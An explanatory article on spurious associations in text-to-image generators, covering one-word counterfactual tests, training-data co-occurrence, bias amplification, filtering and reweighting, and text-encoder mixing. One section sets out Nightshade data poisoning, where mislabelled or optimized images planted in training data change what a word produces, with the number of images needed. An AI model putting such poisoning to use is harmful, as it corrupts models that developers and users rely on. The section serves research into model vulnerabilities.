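# Spurious associations in text-to-image and other generative media models

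## What a spurious association is and how a prompt becomes an image

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train it on captioned images. OpenAI trained its 2022 model, DALL·E 2, on hundreds of millions of them from the internet. The model learns which visual features tend to go with which words, and it uses these patterns to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Models that generate video and sound from text also learn from captioned examples. Most of the details that any of these models fill in go unnoticed, but some are things the user never wanted, such as a weapon, a sexualised body or a charity's logo.

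OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety report on the successor model, lists several harmless prompts that could occasionally produce suggestive images. One begins "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park" and mentions snacks and a checkered blanket. An early version of DALL·E 3 turned this prompt into an image of what the technology news site The Decoder described as a muscular, almost naked man. Nothing in the prompt calls for nudity. It is unclear whether any single word caused it, but "leisurely", "enjoying" and "individual" are candidates.

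A *spurious association* is a learned link between a word in the prompt and content in the output that the prompt doesn't specify or require. The picnic picture looks like the product of one, but to establish that, a tester has to change the words in the prompt and compare the resulting pictures.

### The one-word test

The basic method is to replace one word, hold the rest of the prompt fixed, and count. Two prompts that differ in one word form a *counterfactual prompt pair*. For some feature f of the image (bare skin, say, or a moon in the sky), the strength of the association is

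A = P(f | prompt with the word) − P(f | prompt with a substitute)

where each P is the probability that an image generated from that prompt contains f. Generation involves random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and the tester has to estimate both probabilities from a batch of images. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 24 of 200 images from the picnic prompt show a half-naked person, and that the count falls to 4 of 200 when "quiet" replaces "leisurely". Then A = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, or ten extra half-naked picnickers per hundred images. An A near zero means that the swap makes no difference, and a negative A means that the original word keeps the feature away.

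A depends heavily on the choice of substitute. If "nurse" and "midwife" both make the model much more likely to depict women, swapping one for the other gives an A close to zero and hides both associations. A tester can also compare the prompt with a version that omits the word.

OpenAI published an example of that kind. The first prompt described an elderly gentleman with tan skin reading a newspaper in a park, and the second added the word "Japanese". The man's ethnicity changed, as the user would expect, but so did the blurred scenery behind him, which the added word did not describe. One word can therefore have a high A for both a requested feature and an unrequested one.

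Another pair of prompts from the same document described a woman of unstated ethnicity playing the violin next to a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but when it called him African, she did not take on his ethnicity. Both pairs are illustrations for which OpenAI gave no rates, so they show that such spillover happens but not how often.

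A spurious association also belongs to a particular prompt on a particular system, so it is risky to generalize about a model's associations. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers a later image generator, tested DALL·E 3 again on prompts for a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and 86% of the people in those images were male. The findings are compatible because both the prompts and the version of the system differed, but someone who read only one of them would get the wrong idea of which gender the model tends to produce.

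### Why "spurious" is a judgement

The subtraction doesn't show whether an added feature is a mistake. A picture of a penguin needs a setting, and ice is a sensible guess. The style is also open. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) points out that a valid depiction may be a photograph, a cartoon or a woodcut print. Without learned correlations, a model would have no basis for choosing the setting or the style.

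Some correlations are roughly true of the world but still add details the user didn't specify. If most surgeons in a country are men, a man is the likelier result for "a surgeon", but a model that draws a man every time exaggerates the correlation. OpenAI tested for this by generating 20 images per prompt and checking whether more than one gender appeared. That happened for only 35% of single-person prompts with DALL·E 3 and 46% with the newer GPT-4o generator.

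Other correlations are false or nearly false. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 often depicted blind people with covered eyes and deaf people with covered ears. Few blind people go about with their eyes covered, so a picture that takes the word "blind" this literally represents them poorly.

One can regard all of these links as knowledge. OpenAI advertised its 2025 generator as able to "use everything it knows", and said the model should use context to fill in the many details that a prompt does not specify. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists "significantly enhanced world knowledge" among the improvements. On this view, associations like the one between polar bears and snow are a large part of the model's value to users, who generally don't want to specify such details themselves.

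*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, by Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, takes the opposing view that these links are a defect. It connects them to a known weakness of image-recognition systems, which often identify an object by its usual background. The paper grants that a generator's habits, such as putting ducks on water and polar bears in snow, are "often helpful", but they cause problems when a request is unusual. It defines concept A as contextually contradicting concept B if training has tied A to a third concept, C, that is incompatible with B. For example, training ties butterflies to flowers, so a request for a butterfly in a bee's hive often yields a butterfly on a flower. Similarly, a request for a woman writing with a dart yields a woman with a pen.

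The two views agree that the output is wrong when the user has specified the hive and the model draws a flower. They disagree about prompts that leave such details unspecified, where the answer depends on what users can be presumed to want. OpenAI wants varied people for "a doctor" and uniform ones for "the founding fathers", and it scores the model on both. For the uniform cases, it reported that the people matched expectations 97% of the time, against 92% for DALL·E 3. Both targets seem reasonable, but they rest on a judgment about what each phrase means to a user, which a formula could not have supplied. Assessing harm also takes judgment, because an unrequested moon and an unrequested gun may have the same A, but only the gun is likely to matter much.

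### What falls outside the definition

The word "spurious" already had a narrower use in this field. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 2, as quoted in Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP*, defined "spurious content" as "explicit or suggestive content that is generated in response to a prompt" that is itself neither explicit nor suggestive and shows no intent to obtain such content. The card's example was a prompt for toys that returns real guns. Unlike a spurious association, spurious content must be explicit or suggestive, so a stray logo or a line of subtitles would not count. The definition also does not depend on what caused the output, so it would include one-off accidents as well as learned links.

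In 2022, OpenAI used the term "spurious content" for something close to what it later called "unsolicited content", which is sexual, violent or otherwise restricted material produced from a prompt that shows no intent to get it. Reports of it go back at least to *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021). In that paper's pilot experiments, the prompt "girl in the style of Tumblr" produced images reminiscent of pornography. A spurious association can cause unsolicited content, but most produce nothing that a content policy would forbid.

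A *visual synonym* is a harmless word or phrase that a user picks on purpose to get restricted content, such as "red liquid" in place of "blood". The model may well do the same thing as in a spurious association, and the difference is the user's intention. A tester who has only the prompt and the picture will sometimes have to guess that intention. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 card discusses prompts about a person eating an eggplant, some innocent and some obviously not, and describes the line between them as "hard to draw and highly contextual".

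An attacker can also plant an association by adding doctored image–caption pairs to the training data so that a chosen word triggers a chosen feature. The one-word test would flag both planted and accidental associations, and a tester can tell them apart only from the history of the data. Random errors are easier to exclude. If six-fingered hands appear equally often whichever word the tester swaps in, A is about zero.

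Ambiguous words are a borderline case. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) describes prompts in which a word with two senses, such as "bat", produces both in one image. Both are real meanings of the word, so the error is in using them at once, not in linking them to the word. The study found that this rarely happens when the prompt is explicit. For example, "fruit bat" produces only the animal. The study also reports properties of one object "leaking" into another, which is closer to the case of the violinist who took on the guitarist's ethnicity.

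### From prompt to finished image

An association can enter at several points between the user's text and the picture, and commercial systems have more of these points than the phrase "text-to-image model" suggests.

Many systems begin with *prompt rewriting*, in which a language model edits the user's text before the image generator receives it. In DALL·E 3, GPT-4 expanded vague requests into detailed ones, removed the names of public figures and added attributes to people whom the user had left undescribed. In one odd result that OpenAI shows, the rewriting inserted a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles into a fantasy scene about tiny potato kings. Something similar probably happened with DALL·E 2. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, researchers noticed that the system seemed to be covertly adding words such as "black" and "female" to prompts.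 The generator was following its instructions when it drew people the user had not asked for, so a tester who wants to know what the generator has learned must compare the rewritten prompts. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap between rewriter and generator also made faults much harder to locate. More recent systems do more than rewrite prompts. The "thinking mode" of OpenAI's 2026 generator, for example, can search the web before it draws.

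Next, a *text encoder* converts the prompt into lists of numbers that steer the generation. DALL·E 2 used CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to represent pictures and captions in a common numerical form. According to *A Friendly Face* (2023), a component called the "prior" turned the caption into the numerical representation of an image, and a decoder then produced a matching image. The prior had to produce the representation of a particular picture from the caption alone, so some of the filling-in could happen before any image existed.

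The generator is often a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise. At each step, a neural network uses the encoded prompt to estimate which part of the current image is noise, and the system removes some of that noise. Huberman and colleagues used 50 such steps in their experiments. The broad layout forms first and the fine detail last, and later steps cannot revise the layout. For the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the earliest steps produced a night scene with a moon, and later steps could not change it to match "midday". When the researchers replaced the wolf and the bat with "dog" and "bird" for the early steps and then switched back, they got a daytime scene with the right animals. This is roughly a one-word test carried out inside the generator, and it suggests that the animals were the source of the night scene. How strongly a word affects the image also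 depends on attention, which links words to regions of the picture, and on guidance, a setting that pushes the output further towards the prompt.

An *autoregressive model* instead produces the image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. If c is the encoded prompt and x₁ to xₙ are the pieces, the probability of the whole image is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

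Each piece depends on the prompt and on all the pieces before it. An early patch of night sky would therefore make a later moon more likely, even if no word in the prompt directly favours one. Google's Parti worked this way in 2022, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, and OpenAI describes its GPT-4o generator as autoregressive, unlike the DALL·E series. The two methods can also be combined. One of OpenAI's demonstration images for GPT-4o shows a whiteboard with the chain "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", and Interconnects guessed at a similar hybrid. The whiteboard is a hint at best, and the exact design remains uncertain.

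Finally, many services check the finished picture before the user receives it. In DALL·E 3, an *output classifier*, a model that scores images, could block sexual content. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a *safety reasoning model*, which checks both the inputs and the final image against written policies, after a separate policy check on the request. These checks screen for forbidden content, whatever produced it. They might well block the image of the man at the picnic, but they let a moon at midday through because it breaks no policy.

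## How training data creates spurious associations, and what filtering the data changes

Most explanations of why a model generates a half-naked picnicker, even if the image is blocked afterward, start with the training data, because training pushes a model to reproduce whatever regularities the captioned images contain.

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. The training program takes a picture, adds random noise to it, and gives the model the noisy version together with the caption. The model estimates the noise, and the program then adjusts the model to reduce the error

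L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(yₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that the program added, ε̂ is the model's estimate of it, yₜ is the noisy picture at noise level t, and c is the caption. A squared error is smallest when the estimate equals the average of everything the noise could have been, given the noisy picture and its caption. A model that got this average right at every noise level could start from pure noise and produce pictures in the same proportions as the training set contains for that caption. In other words, it would draw samples from p(image | caption), the probability of each picture given the words.

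The standard diffusion loss has no term for what the caption means. An error in a logo counts just as much as an equally large error in the person wearing it, even if the caption mentions only the person. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, conclude that diffusion models trained this way "memorize spurious correlations within training data". They attribute this to the loss averaging over the data as they are, including accidental associations.

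### A logo that no caption mentions

A model can show a strong spurious association even if it has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pictures captioned "volunteer in Africa", of which 300 show a particular charity's logo, and 1,000 captioned "volunteer in Canada", of which 20 show it. None of the captions mention the logo. (These numbers are invented, but a real charity's logo has reportedly appeared in generated images.) A model that matched this training set perfectly would draw the logo in about 30% of its pictures for the first prompt and 2% for the second, so replacing "Canada" with "Africa" gives A = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

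The captions matter as much as the pictures. Suppose someone adds "with charity logo" to the captions of 270 of the 300 African pictures. Of the 730 pictures that keep the original caption, 30 show the logo, so a model that learned the data perfectly would draw the logo about 4% of the time when given that caption. The logo is now mostly associated with the added words, so a user who leaves them out will mostly avoid it.

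Real models aren't perfect learners in this sense. Few captions on the web occur 1,000 times, so a model has to pool captions with similar wording, and a logo in pictures captioned "aid worker in Kenya" may well affect the images it generates for "volunteer in Africa". *SAGE* (2025) describes a similar problem in CLIP, the model that served as text encoder in several image generators. If most images paired with a text share some incidental feature, CLIP may tie that feature to the text. In a generator, even a less common feature can cause trouble, since a logo in three pictures out of ten is already a nuisance.

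According to *Paper Summary #12* (shreyansh26, 2024), which summarizes OpenAI's work on captions for DALL·E 3, web captions tend to omit background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen. They also tend to omit the number, position, size and colour of objects, and any text in the picture. Logos, subtitles and watermarks often consist largely of text, so captions are likely to omit them too.

Captions can also name things that their images don't show. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, searched Stable Diffusion's training data for named people and art styles. On average, the person or style appeared in only 60% of the images whose captions named it. For example, some captions name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, when she isn't in the picture. A model has no direct way to detect these mismatches.

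Watermarks are the closest real counterpart to the invented logo. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), a judgment of the English High Court, dealt with a claim that included Getty Images and iStock watermarks in Stable Diffusion's output. The model's developer, Stability AI, argued that users controlled the output through their prompts. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a note on the case by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the court found that the company had control, partly because it had chosen the training data and some of the training images carried a visible watermark. The finding is about legal responsibility, but it relies on the same causal explanation as the logo example.

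### Co-occurrence in real training sets

*Co-occurrence* is how often a word in captions and a feature in the paired images appear together in the training data. A raw count can mislead, because a common word and a common feature will often meet by chance. Researchers therefore often use pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, f) = log [ P(w, f) / (P(w) × P(f)) ]

which is zero if the word w and the feature f appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. In the invented set of 2,000 volunteers, the logo appears in 16% of all pictures and 30% of the African ones, so the ratio inside the brackets is about 1.9.

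*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses this measure and finds a strong correlation between CLIP's accuracy and how much the concepts co-occurred in its training data. This fits the trouble Huberman and colleagues had generating an image of a butterfly in a beehive, though CLIP was tested on recognition, which is easier to score than image generation.

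Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, counted co-occurrence across an entire training set. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, of which they could still retrieve about 376 million. They used one model to find the people in each image and others to label perceived gender and race or ethnicity, labeling almost 200 million people in total. About 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women. Because a caption describes the whole image, a model could therefore learn to link the words in most of these images' captions to one gender.

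They then looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Relative to their usual share of the data, men appeared 57% more often in these images, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times the usual rate. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. Some of the captions may be accurate, such as those of news photographs, but a model can still learn the imbalance. The researchers found a related imbalance in machine-written descriptions of the images, where firearms and the military were among the topics most distinctive of Middle Eastern men. A model trained on this data might therefore add an unrequested gun to a picture of a Middle Eastern man, but the study did not check generated images for guns.

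For gender, the study did compare the training data with the models' output. The researchers took a list of thousands of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they collected images that showed only men or only women and had the word in their captions, then calculated the share that showed women. They calculated the same share for images that two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated from prompts like "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per category. A straight-line fit predicting the model's share from the data's share explained 64% of the variance for one version and 63% for the other. In a comparable test of CLIP, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which images were used to test it. The researchers summarize these results as showing that 60–70%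 of gender bias is predictable from direct co-occurrence.

The 60–70% figure concerns differences between categories, such as why "sailor" comes out more male than "client". It doesn't mean that co-occurrence causes 60–70% of the men in pictures of sailors. It is also a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the data or retrain any models. The Stable Diffusion versions were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers only expected to resemble LAION-400M.

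The remaining 30–40% is harder to explain. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of the rest comes from indirect co-occurrence, where a word gains an association through other words that often appear beside it. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white.

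### Whether the model exaggerates its data

A straight line could fit perfectly even if a model doubled every imbalance in its data, so a good fit is weak evidence about the size of the effect. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examine whether models do exaggerate these imbalances. Their answer is relevant to spurious associations in general because it depends on what captions leave out.

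They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", and generated 500 images per occupation and prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For comparison, they drew 500 random training examples per occupation from captions that mentioned it. In both sets, they kept images with a single face whose gender a classifier judged with at least 90% confidence. If G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and the training images, then

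amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated ones, so the score for engineers is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. Across all the occupations and prompts, the average was 12.57 points, which looks like considerable exaggeration.

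But the captions weren't comparable with the prompts, because about 60% of the captions stated the person's gender and none of the prompts did. Captions were also more likely to state the person's gender when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of training images of women had a caption with a gender word, compared with 30% of images of men. Training images of engineers were 40% female when the caption had a gender word and 10% female when it didn't. The prompt "engineer" has no gender word either, and the model's output for it was also 10% female. The 15 points of amplification therefore disappear when the output is compared only with images whose captions had no gender word.

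The training captions and the prompts differed in more than gender words. Training captions containing "president" described heads of companies and sports bodies, while the model, given the word alone, generated heads of state, often American ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions whose wording was closest to the prompts. They then used the training captions as prompts, which removed the mismatch.

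| What they compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| The same, without captions that state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without those that state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification because it includes captions such as "female mechanic", where the wording largely determines the gender shown in the image. Among captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the model nearly mimics its data when the prompt is a training caption.

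Most of the apparent exaggeration comes from comparing short prompts with more detailed captions. The amount left after both corrections varied by prompt, from 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", so something specific to the latter wording still had an effect. One possible cause is the text encoder, CLIP, since nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training data. Another is guidance, which pushes images further towards the prompt. The language model used to find similar captions may also have gender biases.

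Whether the model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data makes little difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Adding thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise the share of women in the training set, but it would probably do little for the bare prompt, because the added pictures go with different words. The logo also persists because of what captions leave out. People mention a mechanic's gender when it surprises them, so the bare word stays associated with the usual gender, and because they hardly ever mention a logo, the bare word stays associated with that too.

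### How few images are enough

A few hundred stray logos can matter even when an image generator learns from hundreds of millions of pictures, because far fewer pictures go with most individual words. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1% of the captions, "fantasy" in 0.04% and "alien" in 0.0087%, or roughly 52,000. Over 92% of the nouns they counted appeared with fewer than 240,000 images each.

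Nightshade is a tool for deliberately planting associations in a model through its training data, a technique known as *data poisoning*. Its designers proposed it as a way for artists to deter unauthorized scraping. It was also an early experiment on how many examples it takes to change what a word means to a model. In the simplest version, the researchers paired captions about one thing, such as dogs, with pictures of another, such as cats. They tried this on 121 objects and art styles and counted an attempt as successful if the poisoned model's picture no longer showed what the prompt named.

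When they trained a model from scratch on a million pairs, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean images related to it in meaning. Adding 500 mislabelled images gave a success rate of 82% according to human judges, and adding 1,000 raised it to 98%. They also updated three existing models with 100,000 new pairs each. The success rate for these models was about 85% with 750 mislabelled images and more than 90% with 1,000.

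The optimized version needed far fewer images. The researchers chose captions that focused tightly on the target word and altered real pictures of dogs so that, to the model, they all looked like typical cats. Fifty such images gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the amount of clean data, averaging about 2% of the clean images related to the concept.

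These counts are easy to misinterpret. A thousand mislabelled images were enough to change what the models produced for "dog" in an update of 100,000 pairs, not in a training set of 600 million. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of those 100,000 pairs, the update contained only about 100 clean captions about dogs, and the mislabelled ones outnumbered them ten to one. The models had seen far more clean examples in their earlier training, nearly a million per concept on average, so the result is still striking, but it mainly shows how easily a late, lopsided batch of data can override an earlier one. The risk is probably greater for companies that keep updating a model on small specialized collections than for those that train once on everything.

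An attacker's images are also more consistent than most accidental ones. Shan and colleagues attribute the potency of their poisoned images to this consistency. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas the poisoned ones all push it in one direction. Most accidental features, such as the settings of volunteers' portraits, also vary a lot, but a logo or watermark looks nearly the same in every picture. I expect a model to learn a logo or watermark from fewer examples than it needs for a typical background, but Shan and colleagues did not test this.

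Verma and colleagues used ordinary training data, without any attack, to estimate how many images of a named person or art style a model needs before its pictures of them become recognizable. The proper experiment would have been to train a new model for each possible number of images, but that would have cost an estimated $10 million per concept in one scenario. Instead, they took 400 names per group, counted the training images for each, scored how closely the generated pictures resembled those images, and looked for the count at which the scores jumped. For Stable Diffusion 1.1, the jump came at 364 images for celebrities, 234 for politicians, 198 for modern art styles and 112 for classical ones. For version 2.1, it came at somewhat higher counts, up to 527.

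This method assumes that the names in a group differ in no important way except their counts, which isn't quite true. Celebrities appear in pictures with other people more often than politicians do, which may be why the model needs more images of them. The model drew a poor likeness of Cacee Cobb, who appeared in 706 training images but was alone in only six. Clutter seems to make it harder for a model to associate a name with the right part of the picture. The thresholds also apply only to things that captions name, so we can't use them to predict when an unnamed logo will start to appear. They suggest, however, that a few hundred ordinary images can be enough to tie a visual feature to a word, even in a dataset of two billion images.

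The 300 logos could also all come from one press picture that many sites have copied. Such duplication had an extreme effect in early versions of DALL·E 2, which sometimes reproduced training images outright. All the reproduced images OpenAI found had many near-duplicates in the data. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the remainder. OpenAI did this to stop the model from copying images, but it should also keep a single widely shared picture from counting hundreds of times.

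### Removing images, and what it did to women

The obvious way to prevent unwanted content is to remove it from the training data. OpenAI filtered sexual and graphically violent images out of DALL·E 2's training data, and its 2022 account remains one of the most detailed descriptions of such a filter by a developer. OpenAI did this partly because the model might otherwise produce such images in response to "seemingly innocuous prompts".

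The filter consisted of two image classifiers. For each category, OpenAI wrote a specification and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then improved the classifiers in rounds, with people labelling the most informative images. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged images, most of which were harmless. To find images the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which known positives they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled images for similar ones.

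Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a cautious setting, because it preferred removing a harmless image to keeping a harmful one. It reasoned that a developer can teach a model more later, but that making the model forget is much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the content policy.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when asked for it, as intended, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

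OpenAI suspected two causes. The data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case a filter for sexual images would have removed more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased. To check, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering, and found that the filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

That gap seems too small to explain why the images of CEOs went from mixed to almost entirely male. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. Perhaps the filter removed an especially large share of pictures of women in business dress, or perhaps the model responded disproportionately to a small change. Without rates for the CEO images, nobody outside the company can tell. But the comparison has an advantage over the studies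 of co-occurrence. It is an experiment in which OpenAI changed only the data and got a different model, so it supports a causal claim.

### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI corrected for the filter's effect by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had removed most often. Its toy example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining photos are two-thirds cats, and a model trained on them would generate too many cats. Multiplying the training loss of each remaining dog photo by two restores the balance, as if each one were in the set twice.

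Real images don't come neatly divided into cats and dogs, so OpenAI estimated the weights with another classifier. This one saw images from the unfiltered and the filtered datasets in equal numbers and estimated which dataset each came from. The weight of an image is then

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

so an image that the classifier gives an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the toy example, dogs are one half of the unfiltered photos and one third of the filtered ones, so a dog gets a weight of 1.5. A cat gets 0.75, and the ratio between them is the factor of two from before. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule, whereas the aim was to pick out broad kinds of images that had become scarcer.

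After reweighting, the changes in how often "man" and "woman" appeared in captions shrank to about 1% each, in opposite directions, though it is unclear from the post which word became more frequent. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its output on the biased examples became much closer to the unfiltered model's. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts are only a proxy, but the weights were computed from images alone, so their effect on captions is a fair independent check.

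The method restores the original dataset, with all of its associations. The model trained on unfiltered data already drew mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI said that fixing biases of that kind was beyond the scope of the work. Reweighting can also have a different goal: Sakurai and Yamanishi use weights of the form P(label) / P(label | other attributes) to try to make the conditions on a model's output independent of each other.

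This weighting can be applied to the invented logo, with the logo as the label and the country as the other attribute. The logo appears in 16% of the 2,000 pictures overall, so an African picture with the logo gets a weight of 0.16 / 0.30, or about 0.53, and a Canadian picture with the logo gets 0.16 / 0.02, or 8. After weighting, both countries have the logo in 16% of their pictures. The word "Africa" no longer affects how often the logo appears, so A is zero. But the 20 Canadian pictures with the logo now count as 160, and a user who asks for a Canadian volunteer is eight times as likely to get a picture with the logo. Anyone who wants no logos at all has to remove the pictures that contain them or change their captions.

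The calculation also requires a record of which pictures show the logo. Sakurai and Yamanishi assume, more generally, that the recorded attributes account for all of the bias, which is false when nobody has noticed the logo. They also assume that every combination of attributes occurs at least sometimes, since weighting can't restore a kind of picture that is missing from the data. OpenAI's version avoids hand-picked attributes, but only because it has an unfiltered dataset to compare against, and no such comparison exists for an association that was in the data from the start.

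Cost is another obstacle, because most reweighting methods require training the model again from scratch. Sakurai and Yamanishi propose fine-tuning an existing model towards a corrected target instead:

target = ε̂ + η × w × (ε − ε̂)

where ε̂ is now the existing model's noise estimate, w is the weight and η is a step size. If the existing estimate is already right, the correction averages out to zero even when the weights are wrong. They prove that, in the ideal case of unlimited data, the step reduces the error on the desired distribution as long as η is less than 2 divided by the largest weight, which would be 0.25 for the logo. They tested the method on synthetic data and on two real datasets from research on fair classification, none of which involved generating images from text, so its value for picture generators is unproven.

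### Looser filters and fuller captions

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important subcategories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI explained that this allowed it to train on more data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, who were overrepresented in the images that the sexual filter had removed.

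OpenAI published no figures for this change, so its size is unknown. The likely drawback is that a looser filter lets in more suggestive pictures, which presumably still show women more often than men. An early version of DALL·E 3 did produce unsolicited suggestive images, and OpenAI found the problem "particularly salient for images of women". It did not say that the looser filters were responsible, and nobody can be sure without a comparison model. But any setting involves a trade-off if sexualized pictures make up a larger share of the pictures of women than of men, because a looser filter keeps more women in the data but also leaves the word "woman" with more sexual content. I think OpenAI's choice was reasonable, given that it could still check the finished images, but it had to rely more on those checks and less on filtering the training data.

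Even a narrow filter can fail to keep its target out of a model's output. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Stability AI removed watermarked images from the training data for later versions of Stable Diffusion, and the experts in the Getty case accepted that this would not completely prevent watermarks in the output. Watermarks are among the easiest features to filter because developers know what they look like.

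The alternative is to keep the pictures and rewrite their captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues attribute image generators' tendency to ignore or confuse words in a prompt to noisy and inaccurate training captions. They trained a model to write highly descriptive captions, and an image generator trained on these captions followed prompts substantially better. This is the same step that cut the rate from 30% to 4% in the logo example, applied on a much larger scale, although their goal was to improve prompt-following rather than reduce spurious associations.

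However, detailed captions widen the gap that Seshadri and colleagues found between captions and users' prompts. Seshadri and colleagues suggest narrowing it by rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. DALL·E 3 narrows it by having GPT-4 expand short prompts into long ones. Either approach can work only for details that the captions mention, so if the captioning model overlooks the charity's logo, the prompt "volunteer in Africa" will keep producing it.

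## How a word's associations reach the image

An image generator given the prompt "a howling wolf" may well draw a moon, even though the prompt doesn't mention one. The training data can explain why the link between the two exists, but not how the word "howling" produces a moon in the image. In a diffusion model, the link passes through the text encoder, then through the layers that connect words to regions of the picture, and the guidance setting can strengthen it along the way. Researchers have tried repairs at each of these points.

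### What the text encoder does to a word

The encoder first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Pelican", for example, becomes "pe", "lic" and "an". Each token starts as a list of numbers that is the same in every prompt. The encoder then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's list with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. This operation, *self-attention*, lets the encoder represent "bat" differently in "fruit bat" and "baseball bat". It can also mix information between words that the user meant to keep separate.

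In CLIP, the text encoder used in early versions of Stable Diffusion, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In T5, the main text encoder of the FLUX image generators, it also depends on the tokens that follow.

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, measured how much mixing takes place. They encoded a full prompt, kept the numbers for one item, replaced all the others with meaningless padding, and generated an image from the result. With "a pool by a table", the token "pool" produced a pool table. With "a green dog", the image produced from the token "dog" showed no trace of green.

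They applied this to items from 1,053 prompts, reporting results mainly for one FLUX model. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, checked whether each item's picture showed anything else from the prompt that did not appear when the item was encoded alone. This happened in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs of items, or about 11%. Most words therefore seem to leave the encoder with little content from their neighbours, so when a prompt for a green dog does produce one, the generator must have combined "green" and "dog" later.

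The 11% is approximate, because the vision-language model matched human judgments in only 81% of a small sample of these cases. The test also looked only for things that the prompt names, so it would have missed associations that come from a word alone, such as a moon in the representation of "howling" in the prompt "a howling wolf".

Most of the errors from this mixing occur when a word has two meanings. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the model drew a zebra crossing, and for "bats fly around a baseball stadium" it drew baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues propose replacing the numbers that represent the affected word with ones computed without the misleading context. One or two tokens usually carry an item's whole meaning ("lic" alone produces a pelican), so they also tried masking the redundant ones. This lowered the failure rate from 16.5% to 13%, a small net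 gain of about 12 pictures across the 339 prompts in that test.

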